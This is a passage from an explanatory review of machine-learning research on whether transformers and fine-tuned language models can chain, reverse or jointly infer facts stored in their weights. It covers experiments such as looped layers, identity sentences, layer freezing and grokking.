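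If the upper layers merely lack the OOD facts, adding the facts there should fix the problem. The group gave layers 6 to 8 of the trained model extra training. They skipped the lower layers and fed in a state for Paul and a state for "doctor", both collected from training chains, with "Vera" as the correct answer. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of chain that end with an OOD fact, after less than an hour of training and without any new chains. This is probably the best evidence for the explanation, because the extra training changes only what the upper layers store.

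### Sharing weights between layers

One proposed explanation is that an ordinary transformer gives each layer its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues suggested letting the layers share memory, and reported that a transformer with shared weights did better on out-of-distribution chains.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built such a model by giving the top four of its eight layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the input in effect passes through one four-layer stack twice. The first pass turns "Ruth, husband" into Paul, and the second pass can look up Paul's doctor with the same weights that learned the single fact. They tried this "looped" design with two architectures, on the synthetic database and on natural-language questions from Wikidata. The table shows accuracy on unseen chains, with the first and second fact in that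 order.

| Looped model and data | ID, ID | OOD, ID | ID, OOD | OOD, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, synthetic | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, synthetic | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The Wikidata results are harder to interpret because real facts contain patterns that can help a model guess. The exact scores also vary with the model. Elsewhere, the group reports about 60% for a looped model on chains of two OOD facts, and a version with only four layers in total reached about 10%.

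Shared weights help only if the second pass can use the first pass's output. The stack learned about Paul's doctor with the word "Paul" as its input, so the representation of Paul retrieved in the first pass has to resemble that input. The cosine similarity between the retrieved bridge entity in layer 5 and the same entity as an input word in layer 1 was about zero (−0.003) in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. Training seems to produce this match because the same weights have to process both forms.

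Two further experiments show that storing the facts in the upper layers isn't enough for every kind of chain. The group kept separate weights for the two halves of the network, but also trained the upper half on all the single facts, fed in as ordinary words. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chains with an ID first fact and an OOD second fact, but fell from over 80% to about 6% on chains with an OOD first fact. It reached only 4% on chains of two OOD facts. Training each half separately on the single facts, and dropping those facts from the ordinary training, raised accuracy to 25% on chains with an OOD first fact and 15% on chains of two OOD facts. The extra training apparently disturbs the common form that OOD first hops depend on, and a chain of two OOD facts needs both hops to work.

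Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested how many passes through its layers a model needs to chain OOD facts. They used Wang and colleagues' two-hop setup and ran the input through a four-layer stack one, two, four or eight times. With a single pass, which makes the model an ordinary four-layer transformer, it never learned to chain OOD facts. Accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the training text) with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. The extra passes made each training step longer but reduced total training time.

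Running four layers twice makes the network effectively eight layers deep, so depth alone might explain the improvement. To rule this out, Kohli and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses the same computation per question. This model found the bridge entity in OOD chains but failed at the second hop, however long they trained it.

Looping doesn't remove the need for long training. The model still memorised its training text first, then generalised to ID chains, and learned to chain OOD facts only once it was nearly perfect on ID chains. In a separate experiment with longer chains, extra passes at test time let a model answer questions with more hops than any in its training text, but too many passes made its answers worse, an effect Kohli and colleagues call "overthinking".

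### Stating each fact in the second position

The other diagnosis blames the training text. Venuto and Venuto kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed only how the text presents the facts. In the chain "Ruth, husband, doctor", the word "doctor" is in third position and the model retrieves Paul in second position. In the single fact "Paul, doctor, Vera", Paul comes first and "doctor" second. They therefore stated every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

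- Usual form: Paul, doctor, Vera.
- Added form: placeholder, Paul, doctor, Vera.

The added sentences put Paul and "doctor" in the positions where the second lookup of a chain would need them. The training text still contained no chain with an OOD fact, but the model eventually answered all the test chains made of two OOD facts. The same model trained without the added sentences stayed near zero accuracy.

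They then removed parts of the added text or the chains to see which were necessary:

| Change to the training text | ID chains | OOD chains |
|---|---|---|
| Added form for OOD facts only | succeed | fail |
| Added form for all ID facts and some OOD facts | succeed | succeed in part |
| Added form for all facts, but no chains | fail | fail |

The first result shows that putting an OOD fact in the right position is not enough for the model to use it as a second hop. Venuto and Venuto suggest that ID facts connect the new format with the chains. The model has already learned to use the ID fact "Paul's son is Karl" as a second hop, and when this fact also appears after the placeholder, the model may come to process it the same way in both contexts. It would then be able to use OOD facts in the same format as second hops too.

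This is plausible but incomplete. The added sentence names Paul directly, so the lower layers could look up his doctor just as they do in the usual form, and the upper layers still wouldn't need to store the fact. The upper layers may already hold a copy of each ID fact, and using this copy for the new format may be more efficient than storing the fact again. If the model handles every fact in the new format the same way, it would store OOD facts in the upper layers too. Patching the trained model could test this, but the published evidence consists of accuracy scores.

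The second ablation suggests that each OOD fact needs its own additional sentence. If so, the model has learned to chain facts presented in a certain format, but not every fact it knows. The method also requires the experimenter to know where a fact will appear in a later question, which is easy when every question has three words but much harder in ordinary prose.

The main result comes from the smaller of the two databases, which has 200 entities, 20 relations and 4,000 facts, of which 200 are OOD. The training text contained 12.6 chains per ID fact, or about 47,900 chains, which is roughly two-thirds of all possible ID chains. Only about 200 chains can be made from two OOD facts.

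On the larger database, generalisation was slower, and the model hadn't reached full accuracy on OOD chains when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect it would have with more computation. The first ablation gave the same result there, but giving the added form to only some OOD facts no longer helped at all.

They conclude that the failure is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. Their experiment supports this for the small database, as does the extra training of the upper layers, which also worked without shared weights. The two diagnoses are compatible. An ordinary transformer can answer these chains if something makes it store the facts where the second lookup needs them, but the usual training text doesn't do this. A looped model can use the same stored fact for either hop.

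### Identity sentences and the shortcut they create

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that a model can sometimes answer two-hop questions even when its training text contains no chains. For each bridge entity, they added a sentence that maps the entity to itself, such as "Paul, Paul". A similar method helped with the reversal curse.

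They added these sentences because nothing otherwise requires a model to connect Paul as an answer with Paul as an input. In "Ruth, husband, Paul" it learns to produce the word, and in "Paul, son, Karl" it learns to respond to it, but nothing in the text states that these are the same person. In a model trained without identity sentences, they took the state that "Ruth, husband" produces and inserted it in place of "Paul" in "Paul, son", and the model completely failed to answer "Karl".

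With the identity sentences, a GPT-2 model could answer two-hop questions, and so could a much simpler one-layer model. The simple model can't perform two lookups in sequence. It just adds up scores from a table $W$, with one row for each word in the question:

$$\text{score}(\text{Karl}) = W_{\text{Ruth},\,\text{Karl}} + W_{\text{husband},\,\text{Karl}} + W_{\text{son},\,\text{Karl}}.$$

The row for the relation "husband" raises the scores of all the bridge entities, and the row for "son" raises the scores of all the final answers. Only the first term can distinguish Karl from the other sons, so the model must have formed a direct link from Ruth to Karl.

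The link comes from the preference of gradient descent for tables with a small nuclear norm, as in the toy tables of the earlier sections. Let the rows be Ruth and Paul, let the columns be Paul and Karl, and let $x$ be the score that no training sentence determines:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The identity sentence supplies the 1 at the lower left. The norm is then smallest at $x = 1$, where Ruth's row matches Paul's and so points to Karl. Without the identity sentence, that entry is also free, and the norm is equally small when both free entries are 0 and when both are 1, so minimizing the norm does not favour the link. Lin, Chen and Xu prove that, with only one relation per hop and enough entities, the full one-layer model gets every two-hop question right with the identity sentences and every one wrong without them.

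They call this a shortcut because the model never retrieves Paul on the way to the answer. It associated Ruth with Karl during training, so at test time it only has to select the right type of answer. Since the model adds up its scores, it would give the same answer to "Ruth, son, husband", and it would still favour Karl if "husband" were left out. They also found a related effect in pretrained models fine-tuned on single facts. When these models learned to answer a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, they also became more likely to name that city after a prompt about where "the novel" was born. The models may also perform two lookups, but because of such links, a correct answer is weak evidence that they do.

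The shortcut works worse when each person has more first-hop relations. If Ruth's husband, boss and neighbour all have sons, she becomes associated with all three sons, and the simple model has no good way to choose between them. Lin, Chen and Xu varied the number of first-hop relations from one to nine while keeping a single second-hop relation. Accuracy was close to 100% with one first-hop relation and fell steadily as they added more, including in models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma. GPT-2's accuracy fell at about the same rate as the simple model's. Lin, Chen and Xu take this as evidence that GPT-2 relies on the same shortcut, but it is only suggestive, because two models can fail on the same questions for different reasons.

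Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. Under these conditions, the state after "Ruth, husband" moved closer to the state for "Paul", unlike in standard GPT-2. This looks more like retrieving the bridge entity, so the identity sentences don't necessarily lead models to a shortcut.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity sentences are necessary for two-hop reasoning in a simplified model. These sentences make the model's representations of Ruth and Paul similar, so what it has learned about Paul carries over to Ruth. Otherwise the two representations remain nearly orthogonal and the model fails. The proof doesn't apply to transformers in general, since Wang and colleagues' model learned to answer ID chains from worked examples alone. It also describes a rather crude form of inference, in which the model answers questions about Ruth's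 husband by treating Ruth as if she were Paul.

Venuto and Venuto also tried identity sentences on their small database, where all 20 relations can occur at either hop, and again left out all the chains. The model fitted its training text almost perfectly, but its accuracy stayed at zero on both ID and OOD chains. This result fits the decline that Lin, Chen and Xu saw as the number of relations grew, though it isn't an exact replication because the two databases differ in several ways.

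## Consequences of new facts taught to pretrained language models

The transformers in most of the two-hop experiments started from random weights, so they had to learn the facts and the rule for combining them from the same text. A pretrained language model can already combine facts given in a prompt. If the prompt says that Ruth's husband is Paul and that Paul was born in 1951, the model can easily work out when Ruth's husband was born. So when researchers fine-tune such a model on invented facts and it misses a consequence, the cause is probably how training stored the facts or how the model retrieves them, rather than a failure to learn the rule.

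### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in two ways. They either put the training documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. The model then had to give the correct conclusion a higher probability than the wrong ones. They used three new datasets:

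- **Reversals.** The text contains 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** The text gives 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model must choose among six statements about troff and yomp.
- **A category hierarchy.** The text describes 110 real categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

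They also used Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities. With those facts in the prompt, the model answered nearly every reversed question correctly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four names, because it always chose names that training had taught it to produce.

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller on the nonsense reversals, possibly because nonsense words are hard to keep track of in a long prompt. Prompting scores also dropped when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On syllogisms, fine-tuning scored above chance but well below prompting. Some syllogisms need little logic, since a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" by association alone.

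In the hierarchy, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. A text that states "birds include eagles" may also state that eagles have wings, which gives the model another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". This fits the success of Kim and colleagues' kinship models, where people also appeared in many connected facts. The hardest test used categories for which the training text gave only the parent category. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped on this test, so the difficulty can't come only from storing the facts in the weights.

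Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version of it. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller model did worse when given the information in its prompt than when fine-tuned on it, so the advantage of using the prompt depends on how well a model can reason about the information there.

### Writing the inferences into the training text

Their remedy is to have a language model write out consequences of the facts before fine-tuning. One prompt asks for rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence. Another supplies the whole training set and asks for everything that follows from one of its documents. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as putting the original text in the prompt. It did better on many of the hierarchy tests.

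The remedy works largely by turning implied facts into stated ones. The single-sentence prompt includes an example of inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". A model following it would turn "femp are more dangerous than glon" into "glon are less dangerous than femp", which is the conclusion being tested. The fine-tuned model then only has to recall it. Lampinen and colleagues similarly say that the information was always hidden in the data and that the added inferences make it more explicit.

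The model does infer consequences of the new facts, but it does so before fine-tuning, when the facts are in its prompt. An experiment would have to test conclusions absent from the generated text to show that fine-tuning on inferences also makes a model better at drawing new ones.

### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 chains, the training text contained the two facts and worked examples of the two-hop question, which asks in which city the person's spouse was born. Some examples gave the answer directly and others included written steps. For the other 243 chains, the training text contained only the two facts, in separate documents, with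 30 wordings of each. They tested the two-hop question on these 243 chains.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. They performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

A low score could hide a weak tendency towards the right answer, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss of the two open models on the correct cities. They compared it with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the right city no more probability than a city from someone else's chain. They then changed how the models learned the facts:

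| Facts to combine | Accuracy without written steps | Loss compared with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | chance | about the same |
| Two invented facts in one document | above chance | lower |
| One invented fact and one natural fact | about 20% | much lower |

The second row is weaker evidence of chaining than it looks. When a document says that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, the model is trained to predict "Showing" with "Russ" already in its context. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this lets the model link Russ to Showing directly. If so, it is using a shortcut similar to the one that identity sentences create. Inserting details about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Inserting facts about ten other couples reduced accuracy to chance, although the loss remained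 slightly lower than for shuffled answers.

One objection to the first row is that the training text may have contained too few chains for the models to learn chaining. Its ratio of chains to facts was 0.5, and Wang and colleagues' models grokked at much higher ratios. Balesni and colleagues accept that this might matter but point out that ordinary pretraining text may not have a high ratio either.

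### One invented fact and one natural fact

For the last row of the table, they taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The model could already know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They repeated this with 17 kinds of invented fact, about 20 facts of each kind, and 63 kinds of question. They trained on no two-hop examples.

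The models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. A model that always combined what it could recall would therefore score about 64% on the two-hop questions, but these models scored about 20%. That score is still good evidence of inference, because Nadia doesn't exist and so no pretraining text can have stated who created her favourite language.

Balesni and colleagues find it surprising that models are better at combining an invented fact with a natural one than at combining two invented facts. Preliminary experiments ruled out differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing as the cause. If fine-tuned facts were stored in the wrong form for inference, a natural second fact shouldn't help.

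The experiments on out-of-distribution (OOD) facts suggest an explanation. An invented fact is much like an OOD fact because it has never been part of a chain. Models trained from scratch could combine an OOD first hop with a second hop they had practised, but not with another OOD fact. The fact about Scala's creator has probably been a second hop somewhere in the pretraining text. This is only an analogy, since nobody can list the chains in that text.

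### Early and late layers

An invented fact can also work as the second hop. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested both positions on OLMo-7b. In the first-hop dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to name the language people speak in his city. In the second-hop dataset, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple.

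They describe three groups of components that have to work together. Informative components store the new fact. Upstream components supply them with the right input, such as a representation of John Doe. Downstream components turn their output into the answer, for example by getting from Tokyo to Japanese. To find out whether a component $C$ is informative, Feng and colleagues give it its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$ while the rest of the model keeps its old ones, and see how much the score $R$ of the correct answer improves:

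$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R.$$

When a fact was used as the first hop, the informative components were mostly in the early and middle layers, at the position of the person's name. When a fact was used as the second hop, they were in the late layers, at the position of the question's last word.

Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning, so the other layers had to store the fact. The table shows the average rank of the correct conclusion among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect. The model without fine-tuning averages above 9.

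| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in all three cases. Two copies of a model can therefore recall a fact equally well but differ in which consequences they can draw from it. Freezing the early layers even improved the second-hop score, presumably because it forced more of the fact into the layers used for a second lookup.

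*Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in two places. A model can add the information while processing the entity's name, or recall it at the final position, just before the answer. Retrieving some facts requires both routes, while either one is enough for others.

These results may explain why one of Balesni and colleagues' interventions failed. They tried to store pairs of invented facts in the right order by training the first fact of each pair in layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second in layers 12 to 24, but the models still couldn't combine them. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and OLMo could barely use a new fact as the second hop when its last eight layers were frozen. The second facts may therefore have been stored too early in the network. Llama and OLMo could differ, so the failure doesn't settle whether correct placement would be enough for a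 model to combine the facts.

The familiarity of the bridge entity could also matter. In the successful experiments, it was something already familiar to the model, such as Tokyo or Scala, while in the failed ones it was another invented person. Balesni and colleagues suspect the same mismatch between answers and inputs that identity sentences are meant to fix. Pretraining may have fixed it for Tokyo but not for an invented person such as Hay. They added a training signal to encourage the model to represent the bridge entity correctly in layer 10. This worked for the training questions but didn't carry over to new people.

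### Why the order of training matters

Fine-tuning a model on a new fact does not show it which questions will follow, so the model must have learned earlier to use facts in the form in which training stores them. Feng and colleagues propose that it learns this when pretraining text states a consequence of a fact it has already stored. The model can then either memorise the consequence or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first, the model can only memorise it, because there is no stored fact to derive it from.

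One experiment randomly assigned animals to cities and used two made-up relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". The training text included both sentences for 80 names but left out which animal belonged to which city. The model was then taught "dax" facts about new people and tested on the matching "wug" conclusions.

The model did much better on the new people if the first stage had mixed facts and conclusions or put all the facts first than if it had put all the conclusions first. It had learned every sentence about the 80 names equally well regardless of the order. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in other models of about the same size. The conclusions-first model still improved slightly, which their hypothesis doesn't explain.

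They also tried to move the learned inference from one model to another. They trained one copy on the facts $F$ and then on their conclusions, and another copy on facts $F'$, which gave the same names different cities. They then added the change from the first copy's second stage to the second copy:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + \left(W_{F,\,\text{conclusions}} - W_F\right).$$

If this change contained only memorised conclusions, the combined model would give the old animals. But the average rank of the new animals, which $F'$ implies, improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A change from training on the conclusions without the facts had little effect, leaving the new animals' average rank at 8.38. The old animals' average rank also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the first model had memorised some conclusions as well as learning to derive them.

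This is direct evidence that training can produce a reusable step from city to animal that works on facts stored separately. However, fine-tuned models often drew these inferences only at certain learning rates. Feng and colleagues focused on the rates where the effect was most reliable, so routine fine-tuning may well do worse.

### Whether every person must appear in a chain

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, make the stronger claim that a model can answer two-hop questions only about people who appeared in chains of facts during pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy, and then fine-tuned the models on questions. The pretraining text included both single facts and chains about one group of people, but only single facts about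 the other group, whose friends and enemies all belonged to that same group.

The table shows accuracy on questions such as when someone's friend was born, for people who weren't in the fine-tuning questions. In some versions, the added text was bare triples instead of sentences, or a mix of the two.

| Chains added to pretraining | People in chains | People never in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
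| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| All four kinds of chain together | 76% | 1% |

With all four kinds of chain, the models recalled 82% of the single facts about people who were never in a chain, so forgetting can't explain the 1%. None of the nine formats that Karmim and colleagues tried improved results for this group, and the models failed three-hop questions about both groups. A network with a Llama-like architecture showed the same pattern.

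The models that succeeded in the first column may have recalled answers from pretraining instead of inferring them. A sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend states the two-hop conclusion outright, and the models succeeded only with chains of this kind. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations with particular people and doesn't teach a reusable rule.

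The second column doesn't quite establish that every person must appear in a chain. These people's friends were never in chains either, so the model had seen both facts in each question only in isolation. The experiment leaves out the mixed case, where only the second fact has been part of a chain. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was never in a chain, yet Llama sometimes named the creator of her favourite language. The evidence fits a narrower condition, that the model must have practised using the second fact, or at least its bridge entity, in the second hop.

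Training on more chains about other facts doesn't seem to remove this condition. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) reports 95–100% accuracy on questions based on Wikipedia, from a small transformer trained from scratch on real facts and many generated ones. That figure comes from comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. On these, the model scored 96% even with facts it had seen only in isolation. On questions that chain two facts, it scored 93% with facts from the training chains but only 7% with isolated ones. Wang and colleagues also found that comparison worked with isolated facts and chaining did not.

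### Known facts that don't support new ones

A model's existing knowledge also varies in how well it supports inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model learn something new, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. To tell them apart, Mehri and Schütze took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. If the label for Europe is "crab", the emblem of Paris in an invented novel is a crab. They fine-tuned models on the emblems of some places and tested whether the models gave the right animal for others, such as Munich. Neither the training data nor the test questions mentioned continents.

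Before fine-tuning, they also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's state above the place name. Across 70 relations, the correlation between this accuracy and success on the new places was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

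The errors fitted the same pattern. If a model wrongly gave Munich the animal that stood for Asia, the probe was more likely to have ranked Asia highly for Munich than the pretrained model was when asked directly. These are only correlations, because nobody changed how readable a relation was to test whether generalisation followed. They may still explain why the models in the Nadia experiment could recall about 65% of the natural facts but use far fewer of them.

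### Larger models and natural facts

Larger models are easy to test on two-hop questions about the real world, but the results are hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They excluded reasoning models, which they couldn't always stop from writing out steps, and counted only questions for which a model knew both of the separate facts. Accuracy was clearly lower when models didn't write out steps, and for many models it was zero in most question categories. The gap seemed to shrink in larger models, but the tested models are well behind the current frontier, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

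As with the questions about capitals, a model may have memorised the answer, since many people have written that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of "Imagine". The two premises may also have appeared in the same document. Balesni and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer without the first entity or the first relation, which excludes lucky guesses but not memorised conclusions.

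Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model can state two facts and combine them in writing, but can't immediately answer a question that depends on both, it doesn't hold the implied fact in a form it can retrieve directly. A higher score in a newer model could come from better inference, or only from training text that stated more of the conclusions.

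## Hidden values that many stated facts jointly imply

An inverse follows from one stated fact and a two-hop consequence from two, but a hidden value, such as Ruth's birth year in the first section, follows only from several facts together. Suppose that ages in a database are whole numbers from 1 to 20. The text never states Ada's age, but it states the ages of five other people and how Ada's age compares with each of theirs.

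| Stated comparison | Other person's stated age | Ages still possible for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is older than Ben | 6 | 7 to 20 |
| Ada is younger than Cora | 15 | 7 to 14 |
| Ada is older than Dev | 9 | 10 to 14 |
| Ada is younger than Elsa | 12 | 10 or 11 |
| Ada is older than Finn | 10 | 11 |

Together these ten facts imply that Ada is 11, although no sentence about her contains a number. Training usually presents such sentences separately and in random order, so the model never processes them all at once.

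### Comparing two stated values

Wang and colleagues first tested comparisons in which the text states both values. Their database has 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute is randomly assigned one of 20 ordered values. Of the resulting 20,000 atomic facts, 18,000 are in-distribution (ID) facts, which also appear in training comparisons, and 2,000 are out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, which appear only on their own. The model answers each comparison with one of three words, which for age are "younger", "contemporary" and "older".

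As with chains, the model generalised only long after it had fitted its training text. Unlike with chains, it eventually succeeded with OOD facts too, because neither lookup depends on the other. A comparison such as "age, Ada, Ben" names the attribute first, and the model then works in parallel:

1. At "age", it prepares the three possible answers.
2. In the lower layers, it looks up Ada's age at the word "Ada" and Ben's age at the word "Ben".
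3. In the upper layers, it compares the two ages and selects an answer.

After grokking, changing the first entity doesn't affect the layer-5 state at the second entity's position, which confirms that the second lookup doesn't depend on the first. Both lookups use the single copy of each fact in the lower layers.

Needing only a single copy of the facts also reduces the storage this solution requires. With 7.2 comparisons per ID fact, memorising everything means storing 149,600 items, 7.5 times as many as the 20,000 atomic facts. For chains at the same ratio, memorising took only 3.9 times as much storage as two lookups.

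### Ages that the text never states

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues removed all 2,000 OOD values from the training text. They added 108,000 comparisons between entities with missing values and entities with stated values, about 54 for each missing value. The text also included the remaining 18,000 values and 437,000 comparisons among entities with stated values, for a total of 563,000 facts.

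The test asked the model to compare two entities whose values were both missing. In the examples above, Ada is older than Ben, who is 6. If Yuri is 4 and the text says he is older than Zoe, then Ada must be older than Zoe. The test included only questions that need two intermediaries, like Ben and Yuri here, and the three possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 33.3%. The model scored 99.3%.

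The model seems to have inferred the missing values rather than searched for suitable intermediaries. When asked for those values in the same format as the stated facts, it gave most of them correctly, although nothing in training rewarded it for doing so. Its accuracy rose gradually during grokking. It had also formed the same parallel circuit as before, so it probably treated Ada's inferred age like a stated one.

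The comparisons contain enough information for this. If Ada is compared with 50 people of random age, the chance that at least one is exactly her age is

$$1 - \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

A person's missing age follows from a single "same age" comparison with someone whose age is known. Without one, it may still follow from comparisons with someone a year younger and someone a year older. Together, these cases cover about 99% of the missing values, using direct comparisons alone.

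This arithmetic also weakens the result slightly. Two well-chosen facts would be enough to determine most of the missing values, so success doesn't prove that the model combines many inequalities to narrow a range. A stricter test would remove every "same" comparison from the text. Even in the current test, though, the model had to infer a value from comparisons, which is the reverse of the comparison task.

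Wang and colleagues also gave the facts to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a prompt. The best score was 37.3%. Gemini's score fell to about 12% when it wrote out its reasoning, largely because it answered that most of the questions had no definite answer. These models date from 2023 and 2024 respectively, and they had to find the relevant facts among thousands, whereas the small transformer had trained on those facts for a long time. Still, the result is the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for invented celebrities, where models could draw inferences from facts in the prompt that they could not draw after fine-tuning on them.

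### Hinton's family trees

The text never states Ada's age, but it does give ages for other people. A network can also infer an attribute that the text never mentions for anyone. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) demonstrated this early on with two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure and twelve people each. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to name the second person given the first person and the relationship.

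Each person had a separate input unit, so at the start any two people were equally similar. Each input had to pass through a small group of units, where the network could develop its own representation of the person. Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, a method for adjusting a network's weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method the same year.

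The family trees yield 104 answerable questions, counting a question with two correct answers, such as two uncles, once. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and held out four, most of which it answered correctly. Simple association between inputs and outputs would have failed, because the network had seen the person in each held-out question only with other answers.

The explanation was in the six units that represented the first person. One learned to distinguish the English family from the Italian one, while others encoded a person's generation and branch of the family. None of these attributes appears in any triple, but many triples constrain them. For example, spouses belong to the same generation, and a father belongs to the generation before his child's.

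Hinton describes how such features support what he calls "micro-inferences". If a unit is active for old people, the network can learn once that an old woman's husband is also old, and apply this to every couple. When it learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too. This works only if Jane's representation has the right units active, because the network could infer nothing about her husband from a random one.

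Four questions are a very small test. The hidden attributes had no names in the network's vocabulary, so only a researcher looking at the units could identify them. The network could also fill in only one particular term of each fact. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, but he chose the simpler design because a larger network would have learned more slowly.

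### Distances between entities that never appear together

Hinton's units had to compress 24 people, which may have led to shared features. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports hidden structure even in networks with enough room to store every fact separately. Each fact states only that two nodes are neighbours in a graph, where many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node.

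The model is given the node at the far end of a path and has to name the first node after the centre. Its training text contained every pair of neighbouring nodes and the answers for 75% of the paths, and the researchers tested it on the remaining paths. Each training answer gave only the first node, without the steps in between. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of six to ten steps, accuracy was far above chance and sometimes reached 100%.

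If the model had to look up one neighbour after another, this would be very hard to learn. Yao and colleagues needed ten times as many questions for each extra hop. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to store the same facts. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of node $u$. In associative memory, the score of $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ is

$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v),$$

where the embeddings are arbitrary and the table $W$ records which nodes are neighbours. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is just

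$$\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v),$$

and the embeddings themselves reflect the shape of the graph.

For example, a text can describe a chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D, by stating only the three pairs of neighbours. These pairs define a matrix called the graph Laplacian, whose first informative eigenvector assigns the nodes the numbers 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. Multiplying A's number by those of B, C and D gives 0.18, −0.18 and −0.43. These products fall with distance from A, although the text never pairs A with C or D.

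The trained models had a similar structure. The embedding of a path's last node resembled the embedding of that path's first node more than it resembled those of other paths' first nodes. The model can then answer in one step by choosing the first node that best matches the last. Models whose embeddings were frozen so that they couldn't take this form failed at the task.

The structure doesn't come from the path questions, because it also appeared when the models trained only on pairs of neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered three other explanations and found evidence against each:

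- **The network has no room for a lookup table.** The same networks could fit small graphs with frozen embeddings, and the geometry also appeared without weight decay.
- **A lookup table is harder to learn.** On small graphs it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
- **Geometry takes less storage.** For graphs like these, a lookup table takes at most twice as much, and sometimes no more.

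It remains unclear why the model learns a global geometry here, even though doing so saves little storage. This complicates the storage-based explanation of grokking but doesn't refute it, because in the comparison experiments the hidden values do take much less space to store than the comparisons.

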